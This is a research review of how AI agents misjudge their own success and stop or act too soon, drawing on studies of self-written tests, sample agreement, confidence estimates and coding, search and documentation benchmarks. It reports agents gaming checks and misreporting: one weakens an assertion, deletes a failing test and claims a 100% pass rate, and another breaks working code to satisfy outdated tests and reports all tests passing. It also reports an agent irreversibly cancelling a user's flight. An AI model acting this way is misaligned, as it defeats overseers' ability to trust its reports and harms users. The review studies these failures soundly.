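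Finally, the agent must keep to the duration it chose. It would always rather stop freely, so if it could renegotiate, the commitment would have no effect. Letting it choose only a minimum or only a maximum wouldn't work either, because it would set the minimum at zero or the maximum at infinity. For an AI agent, the harness could enforce an exact number of steps.

### Tests that an agent writes for itself

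The model isn't about software, and Fernandez and colleagues don't apply it to coding agents, as this section does. A test gives a pass or fail rather than a continuous signal, but the log-odds arithmetic still applies. A pass multiplies the odds that a patch works by the share of working patches that pass, divided by the share of broken patches that pass. An agent that gets this ratio wrong misjudges the precision of its evidence.

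*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a rough estimate of the true ratio. The researchers had coding agents write tests for 619 software problems, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches they had already checked with each problem's official tests. Tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol passed 50.2% of the working patches and rejected 88.6% of the broken ones. At most 11.4% of the broken patches passed, so a pass multiplies the odds that a patch works by about 4.4. The figure is about 4.7 for Claude Opus 5 and about 2.1 for Kimi-K3, a Chinese model.

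Suppose an agent's tests are as good as GPT-5.6-sol's, but the agent believes they pass 95% of working patches and only 5% of broken ones. After a pass, it would multiply the odds that the patch works by 19. In log-odds, that is twice the true weight of a pass, so η is about 2 for this evidence. If the agent correctly starts at a 60% probability that the patch works, a pass raises its estimate to 97%, when the true figure is 87%.

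The overrated test can also displace a better one. In the earlier example, shipping a working patch has a payoff of 1, shipping a broken one −4 and shipping nothing 0, and running a test that is always right subtracts 0.2. If the patch has a 0.6 probability of working, running the reliable test has an expected payoff of 0.4. The agent runs its own test instead, because that test subtracts nothing and the agent expects a payoff of 0.49 from using it. It ships the patch after a pass and drops it after a failure, which has a true expected payoff of only 0.12. The agent chose the worse test because it overrated the information that test provides, not because it undervalued gathering information.

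These ratios are averages, and a particular test can be much weaker. Lu and colleagues describe one that GPT-5.6-sol wrote for Caddy, a web server that failed to start when one of its settings listed several addresses. The test failed on the faulty program and passed once the reference fix was applied, which developers usually take as a sign that a test has caught the problem. But it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and it required an error message for an empty setting, which nobody had asked for. It therefore accepted some broken patches and rejected some working ones. Across the candidate patches for this problem, it passed 49.1% of the working ones and rejected 66.2% of the broken ones. A pass on this test should raise the probability that a patch works from 0.6 to only about 0.69.

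The patches in that study came from many different agents, but when a model tests its own code, the test may repeat the code's mistake. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five language models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written before the code found 25% of the faults, and tests written after the faulty code found 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Even if the later tests never failed a working program, a pass would raise a 0.6 probability that the code is correct only to 0.64. Konstantinou and colleagues selected the faults that were hardest to detect, so a pass would probably raise the probability more for ordinary code.

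A passing test is weakest as evidence when the agent can change the test. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that was repairing a suite of failing tests. It replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with a check that the value was not empty or zero, which almost any value would pass. It also deleted a test it had repeatedly failed to repair, and it reported a final pass rate of 100%. If an agent will edit a test until it passes, broken programs pass about as often as working ones, so a pass is almost no evidence that the program works. A model reviewing a finished patch can make a related mistake by treating the patch's plausible appearance as evidence that it works.

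### Agreement between samples from one model

Another easy way to check an answer is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Some systems stop once enough answers agree. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) describes entering a mathematics competition with a program that made eight attempts at each problem in parallel and cancelled the rest as soon as four gave the same answer.

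Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if the attempts share the same misconceptions. Nitarach gives the standard formula for the number of independent attempts that N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two attempts. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6.

If each attempt is a noisy reading of the truth with normally distributed errors, an agent that treats the readings as independent gets log-odds that are too large by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. This factor corresponds to η in the model of Fernandez and colleagues. For eight attempts with ρ = 0.3, it is 3.1, so an agent that started from even odds and is now 96% sure should be about 74% sure. Unlike η in their model, the factor grows with every attempt, so the agent becomes more overconfident the longer it samples.

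Fixing the number of attempts in advance would not solve this problem. In the model of Fernandez and colleagues, watching for longer always helps because the noise is new at every moment and averages out. Repeating attempts does not remove a misconception that they all share. With ρ = 0.3, even an unlimited number of attempts provides no more evidence than 3.3 independent ones, so the agent eventually needs a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable test or an answer from the user.

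It is harder to establish how correlated the errors are. Nitarach reports that all 19 estimates of ρ in the competition data were negative, and concludes that the attempts were already as independent as they could be. But the formula estimates each problem's success rate from the same attempts whose correlation it measures. When some of the N attempts succeed and others fail, it therefore gives −1/(N − 1), or −0.143 for eight attempts, whatever the model does. The estimates also exclude every problem on which all the attempts failed, where a shared error would do the most damage.

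More direct evidence comes from counting how often wrong answers match. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), researchers put trivia questions to two models and sampled three more answers to each question. All three supported the original mistake in four of the nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of the eight by Claude Sonnet. These numbers are small, but the pattern also appears on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that in all twelve combinations of model and test, agreement weakly predicted whether the majority answer was right, with correlations no higher than 0.6. GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the study, agreed with itself most on a set of difficult science questions, where its agreement was least informative. For a smaller model, the majority answer was wrong half the time even when at least 80% of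 the samples agreed.

Reasoning before answering makes a model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on 500 mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

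However, reasoning also made the models wrong less often. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two changes roughly offset each other, and majority voting remained about as useful as before, relative to the improvement still possible. An agent using such a model will therefore meet fewer wrong answers, but a larger share of them will probably have unanimous support.

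### Lessons from searches that stopped early

So far, we have treated η as a fixed mistake. It is harder for an agent to correct η from experience because an agent that stops searching never finds out what it would have found next, so its record of when further searching paid off is incomplete.

*Mislearning from censored data* (Kevin He, 2022) shows how this gap can mislead a learner that misunderstands how successive results are related. In its main example, a series of managers each fill one job and learn about the quality of the applicants from their predecessors. A manager who likes the first candidate stops, so the record contains second candidates only where the first was poor. The managers also commit the gambler's fallacy by expecting a good candidate to follow a bad one. When the second candidate is only average, they conclude that the pool is worse than it is. They then accept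 weaker first candidates, which makes the record even more one-sided.

Treating related results as independent leads to the same outcome. Suppose an agent makes a first attempt at each task and can keep it or replace it with a second attempt without penalty. First attempts have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because both attempts face the same difficulties, the second is on average half as far above or below 0 as the first. The best rule is to try again whenever the first attempt is below 0, since the second will on average be only half as bad.

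The agent starts with this rule but believes the attempts are independent. It sees second attempts only after poor first ones, which average −0.80, so the second attempts average −0.40. It concludes that second attempts average −0.40 in general, and starts keeping any first attempt above that. Now it tries again only after worse failures, and the second attempts it sees average −0.53. The threshold eventually settles at −0.61. By then the agent keeps a first attempt of −0.5, although a second would average −0.25.

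The general formula for the average that the agent wrongly infers is

inferred average = true average − (γ − r) × (average of all first attempts − average of those it replaced).

Here r measures how strongly the second result tends to reverse the first, and γ is how strongly the agent believes it does. In the example, r is −0.5 because the attempts resemble each other, and γ is 0. The agent stops too early whenever γ is greater than r, provided neither is so far below zero that a good first result becomes a reason to continue. If the agent instead believes the attempts are more alike than they are, it stops too late.

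An earlier version of the paper, *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018), notes that the series of managers could instead be a single learner that faces the same problem repeatedly and considers only the current round each time. The result could therefore apply to an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next, though neither version tests it on such an agent.

The error occurs only when the record is incomplete and the agent holds the mistaken belief. An agent that understood the correlation would learn the right average even from incomplete records. An agent with the mistaken belief would also learn it if it always saw the second result, because the cases where the first attempt was good would balance those where it was bad. A designer could supply the missing cases by having the agent make a second attempt on randomly chosen tasks, regardless of how the first attempt went, and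 estimate the value of trying again from those tasks alone.

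## How well agents predict their own success

When researchers ask AI agents to estimate how likely they are to succeed at a task, the estimates are nearly always too high. In many experiments, the estimates are also little help in telling which tasks an agent will complete and which it will fail. This second problem is harder to fix, because lowering all of an overconfident agent's estimates doesn't improve how they rank the tasks.

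Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared estimates of success made at different stages of the same work. They gave three models 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. It could read files but not run code, so it could not check its estimate by running tests.

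The table gives the average estimate at each stage, followed by the AUROC, for which 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
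| After the work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The estimates made after the work exceeded the success rates by 34 to 55 percentage points. With 100 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, far too small to explain these gaps. The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for working patches were below 30%.

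The Brier scores show how little information the estimates contained. Always stating the model's average success rate would have scored 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, where lower is better. The best scores from the reviews before and after the work were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. (The constant forecast does have the advantage of knowing the success rate.)

### Before the work: whether to start

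An estimate made in advance can help an agent decide whether to attempt a task, pass it to a stronger model or leave it to a person. Gemini's estimates were useless for this because they averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room to tell one task from another. GPT and Claude ranked the tasks somewhat better than chance, and all three models did slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review of the finished patch. But the samples are small. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70), so the difference could easily be chance.

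Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Beforehand, the model put the chance of success at 45%, because the solution depended on exact names inside the Chromium browser engine that it could not look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

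In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested newer models on command-line tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much more reliable success rate than a single attempt. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its chance of success by 13 percentage points on the easier of two task sets and 15 points on the harder one. Two models small enough to run on a consumer device overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. Every model gave lower estimates on the harder set, but its estimates fell by less than its success rate did.

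GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score on the easier set, 0.21, but it would have done at least as well by always stating its average success rate of 73%, which would have scored 0.20 or lower. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. This suggests that the models may judge how difficult a task looks without allowing for their own limits.

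An agent that relies on such estimates will start too many tasks, as Barkan and colleagues found when they offered models paid contracts. It will also hand too few tasks to a stronger model or a person when doing so would save the most work.

### During the work: whether to continue

In the coding experiment, confidence tended to fall whether or not a run was going badly, so a drop was a poor reason for a harness to stop the run early or call for help. Confidence fell over the course of 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, and average confidence in runs that eventually succeeded stayed within 5 points of the average in those that failed. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so a harness that stopped Claude after a steep drop would have been slightly more likely to stop a run that was about to succeed.

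Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its success rate of 27%. This is the only underconfident average in the study, and the difference is barely larger than the margin of error. At the same point, GPT and Claude each had a calibration error of 0.19, their lowest from any prompt during the work. Their estimates were falling for nearly every task and were passing close to the true success rate, so the low error is not good evidence of better self-knowledge.

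The result is similar for agents that search the web. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models research difficult questions, using up to 80 tool calls per question, and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The average AUROC at that point, across 15 combinations of model and question set, was at most 0.60 for stated confidence and for every measure based on token probabilities (the probabilities a model gives to each fragment of text it writes). The AUROC for stated confidence was still below 0.70 when 90% of the run was over, then jumped to 0.85 at the last step.

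Li and colleagues also report how well different confidence cut-offs detect failing runs, and their results can be used to estimate how many successful runs each cut-off would end. If a harness stopped every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, it would end 62% of the runs that were going to fail and roughly half of those that were going to succeed. A 90% cut-off would end 96% of the failures and nearly nine in ten of the successes.

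Early confidence may predict so little because agents often abandon the line of search it refers to. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began by looking for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence. It changed its search terms twice as its confidence fell to 55%, then found the right man and finished at 95%. The question comes from BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions on which 87% of runs contained at least one such change of direction, with an average of 8.5 changes per run.

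Confidence was only weakly correlated with success before an agent's last change of direction, and the correlation grew steadily afterwards. But agents have more evidence by then, so the correlation might have grown anyway. Early confidence also predicted success poorly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, even though Li and colleagues detected a change of direction in only 37% of the runs there. Changes of direction therefore probably explain only part of why early confidence is a poor predictor.

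Confidence was more informative on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where three of the models had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that has already changed files can't switch approaches as easily as one that has only read web pages, so its early prospects are a better guide to the result. Kaddour and colleagues also tested agents on coding, and their halfway figures ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. The two experiments used different models, tasks and ways of asking for confidence, so it isn't clear which of these explains the difference in results.

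The task would be harder for a harness than either experiment implies, because the researchers located the halfway point after each run had ended. An agent at its twentieth step doesn't know whether the run will take 25 steps or 80.

An agent should sometimes continue even when its low confidence is accurate. If a failed attempt does no further harm, an agent with a 17% chance of success should finish whenever success is worth more than about six times the cost of the remaining steps. It should stop only if the expected gain is below that cost, or if starting again offers a better chance for the same money.

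### After the work: whether to submit or hand over

Once an agent has finished, it can submit its work, check it again, start over or hand it to a person. For web research, the agent's stated confidence is a useful guide to this choice. A harness that rejected every answer with a final confidence below 90% would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the answers it rejected would be wrong. It would also reject about one in six of the correct answers.

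Li and colleagues tested two ways of using an agent's confidence. One harness made the agent pause and rethink whenever its confidence dropped during a run. The other let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was low, adding a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting produced more correct answers with both models tested and on all three question sets.

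The final scores ranked the answers well but were far too high, with an average calibration error of 0.34. A stated 90% can therefore serve as a cutoff for submitting answers, but a designer would have to choose that cutoff from past results. An agent that took its 90% literally and compared it with a threshold calculated from the consequences of each choice would submit too many wrong answers.

The reviewers in the coding experiment did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. When Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, only about 20% of the patches worked. The agent in the earlier patch example ships without a test only when its confidence is above 95%. It would still run the test at GPT's average estimate of 73%, but would skip it at the near-certainty Gemini often reported.

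This contrast probably has to do with the evidence available at the end. A web search often either finds a page that matches every clue or clearly fails to, while a patch can look complete and still fail a test that the reviewer isn't allowed to run. On Terminal-Bench, where agents could run commands and see the output, the final AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87.

Suvarna and colleagues tested this kind of judgment by having models choose the best of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 finished attempts at each task. On the easier task set, a random choice would have succeeded 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%, since some tasks had no successful attempt. GLM-5.2 chose a successful attempt for 65% of the tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts, for 54%. The models could read the record of each attempt, including the output of its commands, but couldn't run tests of their own.

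### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues found that overconfidence fell when they told the reviewer to find problems with a patch instead of asking whether it was correct. One patch added a single line that was supposed to make the book catalogue Open Library return a new kind of identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Reviews that looked for bugs cost $0.52 on average, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

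Lowering its estimates improves any overconfident reviewer's calibration, even if it has learned nothing about the patches. The researchers therefore compared how far estimates fell for working and failing patches, to see whether the new instruction also helped reviewers recognise bad ones.

GPT's estimates fell by 11 to 12 points whether or not the patch worked, and the AUROC did not improve. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method that fits a simple curve to past scores and outcomes, reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01 without a second review, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. The instruction does seem to have added information for these two models, but the experiment included only 22 successes by Gemini and 27 by Claude, and neither difference is statistically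 significant.

GPT's scores hardly distinguish good patches from bad, so after recalibration nearly all of them must be close to 35%, the average success rate. With the payoffs in the patch example, an agent using the recalibrated scores would send almost every patch to the reliable test. That is much better than shipping the patches, but an agent that knew only its average success rate would do the same.

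Consulting other models would not have helped much either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the reviewers looked for bugs, all three agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

### Estimating success from the record of the run

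A designer can estimate an agent's chance of success from its token probabilities instead of asking the agent for a number. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate 48 measures from the probabilities the model assigned to each token it wrote during a run. The measures include how these probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, what they are at the beginning and end, and how long the run is. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model trained on past runs with known outcomes, then converts these measures into a probability of success.

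The method corrected the overall level of confidence much more than how well confidence ranked successes above failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, it reduced the calibration error of the agents' stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.03, but AUROC, which measures the ranking, rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of the improvement there probably came from learning how rarely the agent succeeded. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, AUROC rose more, from 0.59 to 0.71.

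The regression can be badly calibrated on kinds of tasks that were not in its training data. After training on multiple-choice exam questions, it had a calibration error of 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. Training on seven varied question sets worked better. The calibration error was then 0.12 on GAIA, a test of multi-step assistant tasks not included in its training. This was slightly lower than after training on GAIA itself, although the ranking was worse. The method also needs token probabilities, which not every company provides. Because it used complete runs in these tests, it applies mainly to the decision to submit or hand over, when the money for the run is already spent.

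*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows how a predictor can score well without evaluating what the agent did in an attempt. The experiments used recorded runs of a small model in three simulated environments, two text-based household or adventure games and an online shop. Before the model was trained to predict failure, its stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. A formula that used only the number of steps and the length of the model's output reached 0.79 to 0.86, presumably because longer runs tend to fail more often.

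Hathidara separates three reasons why a score might predict success: the task is easy, the run is close to its end, or this attempt is going better than others at the same task. Isolating the third requires comparing attempts at the same task and at the same step. Li and colleagues compared runs at the same fraction of their length, but they pooled questions of different difficulty, so part of their 0.85 may come from agents recognising hard questions.

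A confidence score that reflects how hard a task is can help an agent decide whether to hand the task to a person. When the agent is deciding whether to restart, the score is useful only to the extent that it shows something wrong with the current attempt, because the task will be just as hard the next time.

### Is the stated number what the agent acts on?

In the coding experiment, the estimates came from a separate copy of the model and never reached the agent doing the work. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) also collects probabilities through a separate query, and the agent's stopping rule and choice of tools don't depend on the answer. These designs measure how well a model forecasts success, but they can't show that a high forecast caused an agent to stop working.

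The earlier experiments by Kumaran and colleagues and by Smolin and Wilder suggest that a model's confidence influences its decisions. But an agent partway through a long task might stop out of habit or because its instructions describe finished work.

An agent's stated confidence also depends on how the researcher asks for it. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points for the same patches. Some of that drop came from finding real bugs, but GPT's estimates fell almost uniformly, so neither 73% nor 61% was obviously the model's true belief. Li and colleagues collected confidence from one model in three ways and found the same pattern over time with each, which supports their conclusion about ranking more than any particular level of confidence.

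A model may also contain better information about its chances of success than its stated confidence conveys. In Hathidara's untrained agent, the average uncertainty in the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments. For the much larger models studied by Li and colleagues, stated confidence was the better predictor. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tests whether a coding agent's internal activity as it chooses an action encodes whether it will eventually succeed.

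These doubts matter most for explaining why an agent stops on its own. If a harness decides when the agent stops, the number only has to predict success on the tasks at hand, whether or not the agent believes it.

### Newer models and how often they guess

The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are no longer the best available, and later models may well have smaller gaps between confidence and success. But the gap can shrink without models getting any better at judging their own work. Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance that its finished patches worked, when 22% did. A successor that gave the same estimates and succeeded 75% of the time would look almost perfectly calibrated on average, even if it still couldn't tell its good patches from its bad ones. If people then gave it harder work, the gap would widen again.

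Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* provides comparable figures for late 2026 on a related question, how often models guess when they don't know a fact. It reports the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, partially or not at all. The rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It is 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so a high rate can fall between one company's models.

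A model that knows more answers doesn't necessarily guess less when it doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the current questions correctly. Its overall score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, and its overall score was 54, so it must have answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 would be the better choice if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right answer did good, and Carbon would be better otherwise.

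A high guessing rate can result from overconfidence or from a willingness to take risks. A model that answers every question and is right 70% of the time has a guessing rate of 100%, even if it is well calibrated and gives each answer 70% confidence. The questions also test memory alone, without tools (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An agent that can search could look up the answer instead of guessing or declining, and its guessing rate doesn't measure how often it would do so.

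## Acting too soon in search, coding and tool use

Most evidence that agents act too soon is ambiguous, as guessing rates are. Researchers usually see only that an agent answered, submitted its work or changed something, and that the result was wrong. To show that the agent acted too soon, they would also have to show that it could have taken another step first and that the step would have been worth taking.

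### When acting early is premature

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of acting too soon. A user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Some leading models cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed, which left the user with no flight. The agent could not reverse the cancellation, but it could easily have looked up the seats first and would have understood the answer.

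An agent has acted too soon if, given what it knew at the time, another step would on average have been worth the time and resources. Acting early is therefore often reasonable. An agent that can undo a change in a second may as well try it, and a corrected typo rarely justifies an hour of testing.

A wrong result doesn't prove that an agent stopped too soon, and an agent can get the right result without checking enough. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis that found a poor process, such as missing verification or blind retries, in 10.7% of successful coding runs.

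An agent may also lack the skill to use more information. Researchers could test for this by restarting an agent many times from the point where it acted, letting it act at once in half the runs and making it take another step first in the rest. Suppose a working patch scores 1, a broken one scores 0, and an extra test run subtracts 0.05. If 60% of patches work when submitted at once and 75% work after the extra test, the agent was stopping too soon. If the extra test raises the share only to 62%, the agent was right to stop, even though 40% of its patches were broken. A better programmer might have learned more from the same test output, but running the test would lower this agent's average score.

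An agent can act too soon without being overconfident. It may be unsure but act anyway because its training rewarded finishing, it is about to reach a step limit, or its instructions require a result. Distinguishing these cases from overconfidence would require recording the agent's own estimate, when it acts, of the probability that it is right. The main benchmarks of premature action do not record this estimate.

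### Search agents that answer without good evidence

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that examines whether search agents have good evidence before they answer. It covers 28,493 recorded runs on seven sets of factual questions. The runs came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with and without worked examples in its prompt, and from four agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

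Another language model judged whether each search result contained enough information and whether that information was clear, for example by not mixing up two films with the same title. Evidence counted as good if it met both conditions. Shao and colleagues called a run overconfident if the agent gave a final answer without ever finding good evidence. This happened in 63.1% of the untrained model's runs, 51.1% when its prompt contained examples, and 35.3% of the trained agents' runs.

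*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that write software documentation, cites a much higher rate from the same work, with trained search agents answering too early in 76.5% of runs. That figure appears in one sentence in an appendix, with no explanation of how it relates to the 35.3% in the main results. The lower figure is safer to use because it has a stated definition and is consistent with the rates for the four trained agents, which range from 22.6% to 46.1%.

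The definition has a weakness, however, because the judge saw the search query and its results but not the question the agent had to answer. If the question is where a film's director was born, the agent might search for the director's name, get a clear and sufficient result, and then guess the birthplace. SeekBench would count that run as having good evidence. It would also count an agent as overconfident for combining two incomplete results into a complete answer.

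Shao and colleagues did not make the agents that answered early keep searching, so they could not measure how much those agents would have gained. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without supporting evidence, but part of this gap probably arises because easy questions produce both good evidence and right answers. Agents that refined their queries or asked follow-up questions moved from poor evidence to better evidence faster than those that repeated a query, so a useful next step was sometimes available.

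Some of the failures clearly came from a lack of skill. Even with good evidence, the trained agents were wrong about two times in three. Shao and colleagues gave the untrained model's search results to Search-R1, one of the trained agents, which answered without searching further. Its answers scored 3.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than the untrained model's own, so the untrained model had collected information that it failed to use.

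Shao and colleagues inferred overconfidence from the agents' behaviour without asking them for probabilities. The scoring could also explain that behaviour. A wrong answer and no answer both score zero, so an agent with no useful searches left should guess, however unsure it is.

### Documentation agents that stop investigating

DoGBench gives an agent a software project and either a change to its code or a report of missing documentation. The agent must decide whether the documentation needs updating and, if so, update it. The best of seven agents scored 47.3 out of 100. Liu and colleagues examined the recorded steps behind 1,267 submissions to find out why they fell short.

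In 36.0% of the submissions, the agent described a feature without examining how people use it. In 33.1%, it stopped before reaching the decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, it found one page to edit and did not look for other pages the change affected. A submission could have more than one of these faults.

Other submissions failed even though the agent had found what it needed. In 27.5%, it had seen relevant evidence but did not keep track of what the update had to cover, and in 26.3% it drew too broad a conclusion from partial evidence. One agent wrongly wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software, uses a certain method by default for both installations and upgrades. Further down the page, the same agent explained that releases created with version 3 keep the old method, so more research would not have prevented the mistake.

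DoGBench gives some evidence that the agents could have taken a further step, because the missing evidence was usually available to them. They had no internet access, but in a review of 683 runs on tasks that no agent had done well enough to merge, only 10 had tried to fetch outside evidence that a correct update required. The benchmark doesn't show how much a further step would have improved the result, because nobody restarted the agents and made them look further. Comparing good submissions with bad ones wouldn't show this either, since only 1.3% had no material defect.

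Run length was a poor measure of whether the agent had investigated enough. Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the causes of failure and the number of turns or tokens, and agents put hardly any more effort into harder tasks. An agent can stop investigating after a few minutes and then spend a long time polishing an incomplete account.

Liu and colleagues suggest that agents fail to recognise their own uncertainty, but they did not measure confidence. They also suggest that training may reward the finished result but not a careful search, and that agents may not know enough about who will read the documentation. An agent could be well calibrated about the page it edited and still stop too soon because it underestimates the chance that another page needs changing.

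### Coding agents that test their work and still submit it broken

Current coding agents seldom seem to act too soon in the most obvious way, by submitting untested work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps checked. A more common problem is code that passes the agent's tests but is still wrong.

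*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents on 280 sequences of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request built on code the agent had written earlier in the sequence. Hidden tests checked every submission, but the agents did not see the results. The agents completed an average of 51% of the sequences. They could make unlimited calls to the model, so a step limit is unlikely to explain why they submitted faulty work.

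To see what agents had checked, Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 submissions that failed the hidden tests and 300 that passed, from earlier runs by five models.

| Before submitting, the agent | Submissions that failed | Submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| ran the project's own test suite | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| saw its last test run pass | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| saw its last test run pass, then claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

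A passing last run was no more common before good submissions than before bad ones, so it was not evidence that the work was right. A pass was much stronger evidence in the earlier study by Lu and colleagues, but agents in ordinary use probably revise their code until their tests pass, which makes the final pass uninformative. In at least 43 of the 300 failures, however, the agent's own output had named a failing test that also failed in the hidden check, and the agent submitted without fixing it.

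Rereading the code would not have helped much. When the ten models reviewed finished work, half of it wrong, they judged it correctly only 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, which looks like overconfidence. The GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code yet still submitted faulty work of their own, so a general tendency to believe that code is right cannot explain all the failures.

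Cuadron and Gupta then told agents that a submission had failed, without saying why, and gave them one more chance. Five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their failures this way. Naming the failing tests raised the rate from 30% to 46% for GPT-5.6, while restarting the agent without any message did not help. Agents could often fix their mistakes once told that a submission had failed, but this feedback came from hidden tests they could not run. Many of these submissions were therefore wrong but not premature, unless the agents could have written better tests themselves.

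An extra check can even do harm. Claude Fable 5 was once asked to add a function to the lkml project. It ran the project's tests and confirmed that the two that failed had also failed before it began. Those tests were out of date because work on an earlier request had changed the behaviour they checked. The agent changed the working code to make them pass, which broke two features it had built correctly, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

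### Cheap checks that agents skip

*FeatureArc* provides better evidence of skipped steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build software features in several stages. In 367 stages, the agent's last test run failed. The agents dismissed the failure as unrelated to their work or older than it in 321 of these stages. In only 23 of those 321, they first checked whether the failure was new by running the same test on the code as it stood at the start of the stage.

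It's less clear how often the check would have helped, because Wang and colleagues don't report how many faulty stages it would have caught. Stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time, so the agents were often right to ignore the failure.

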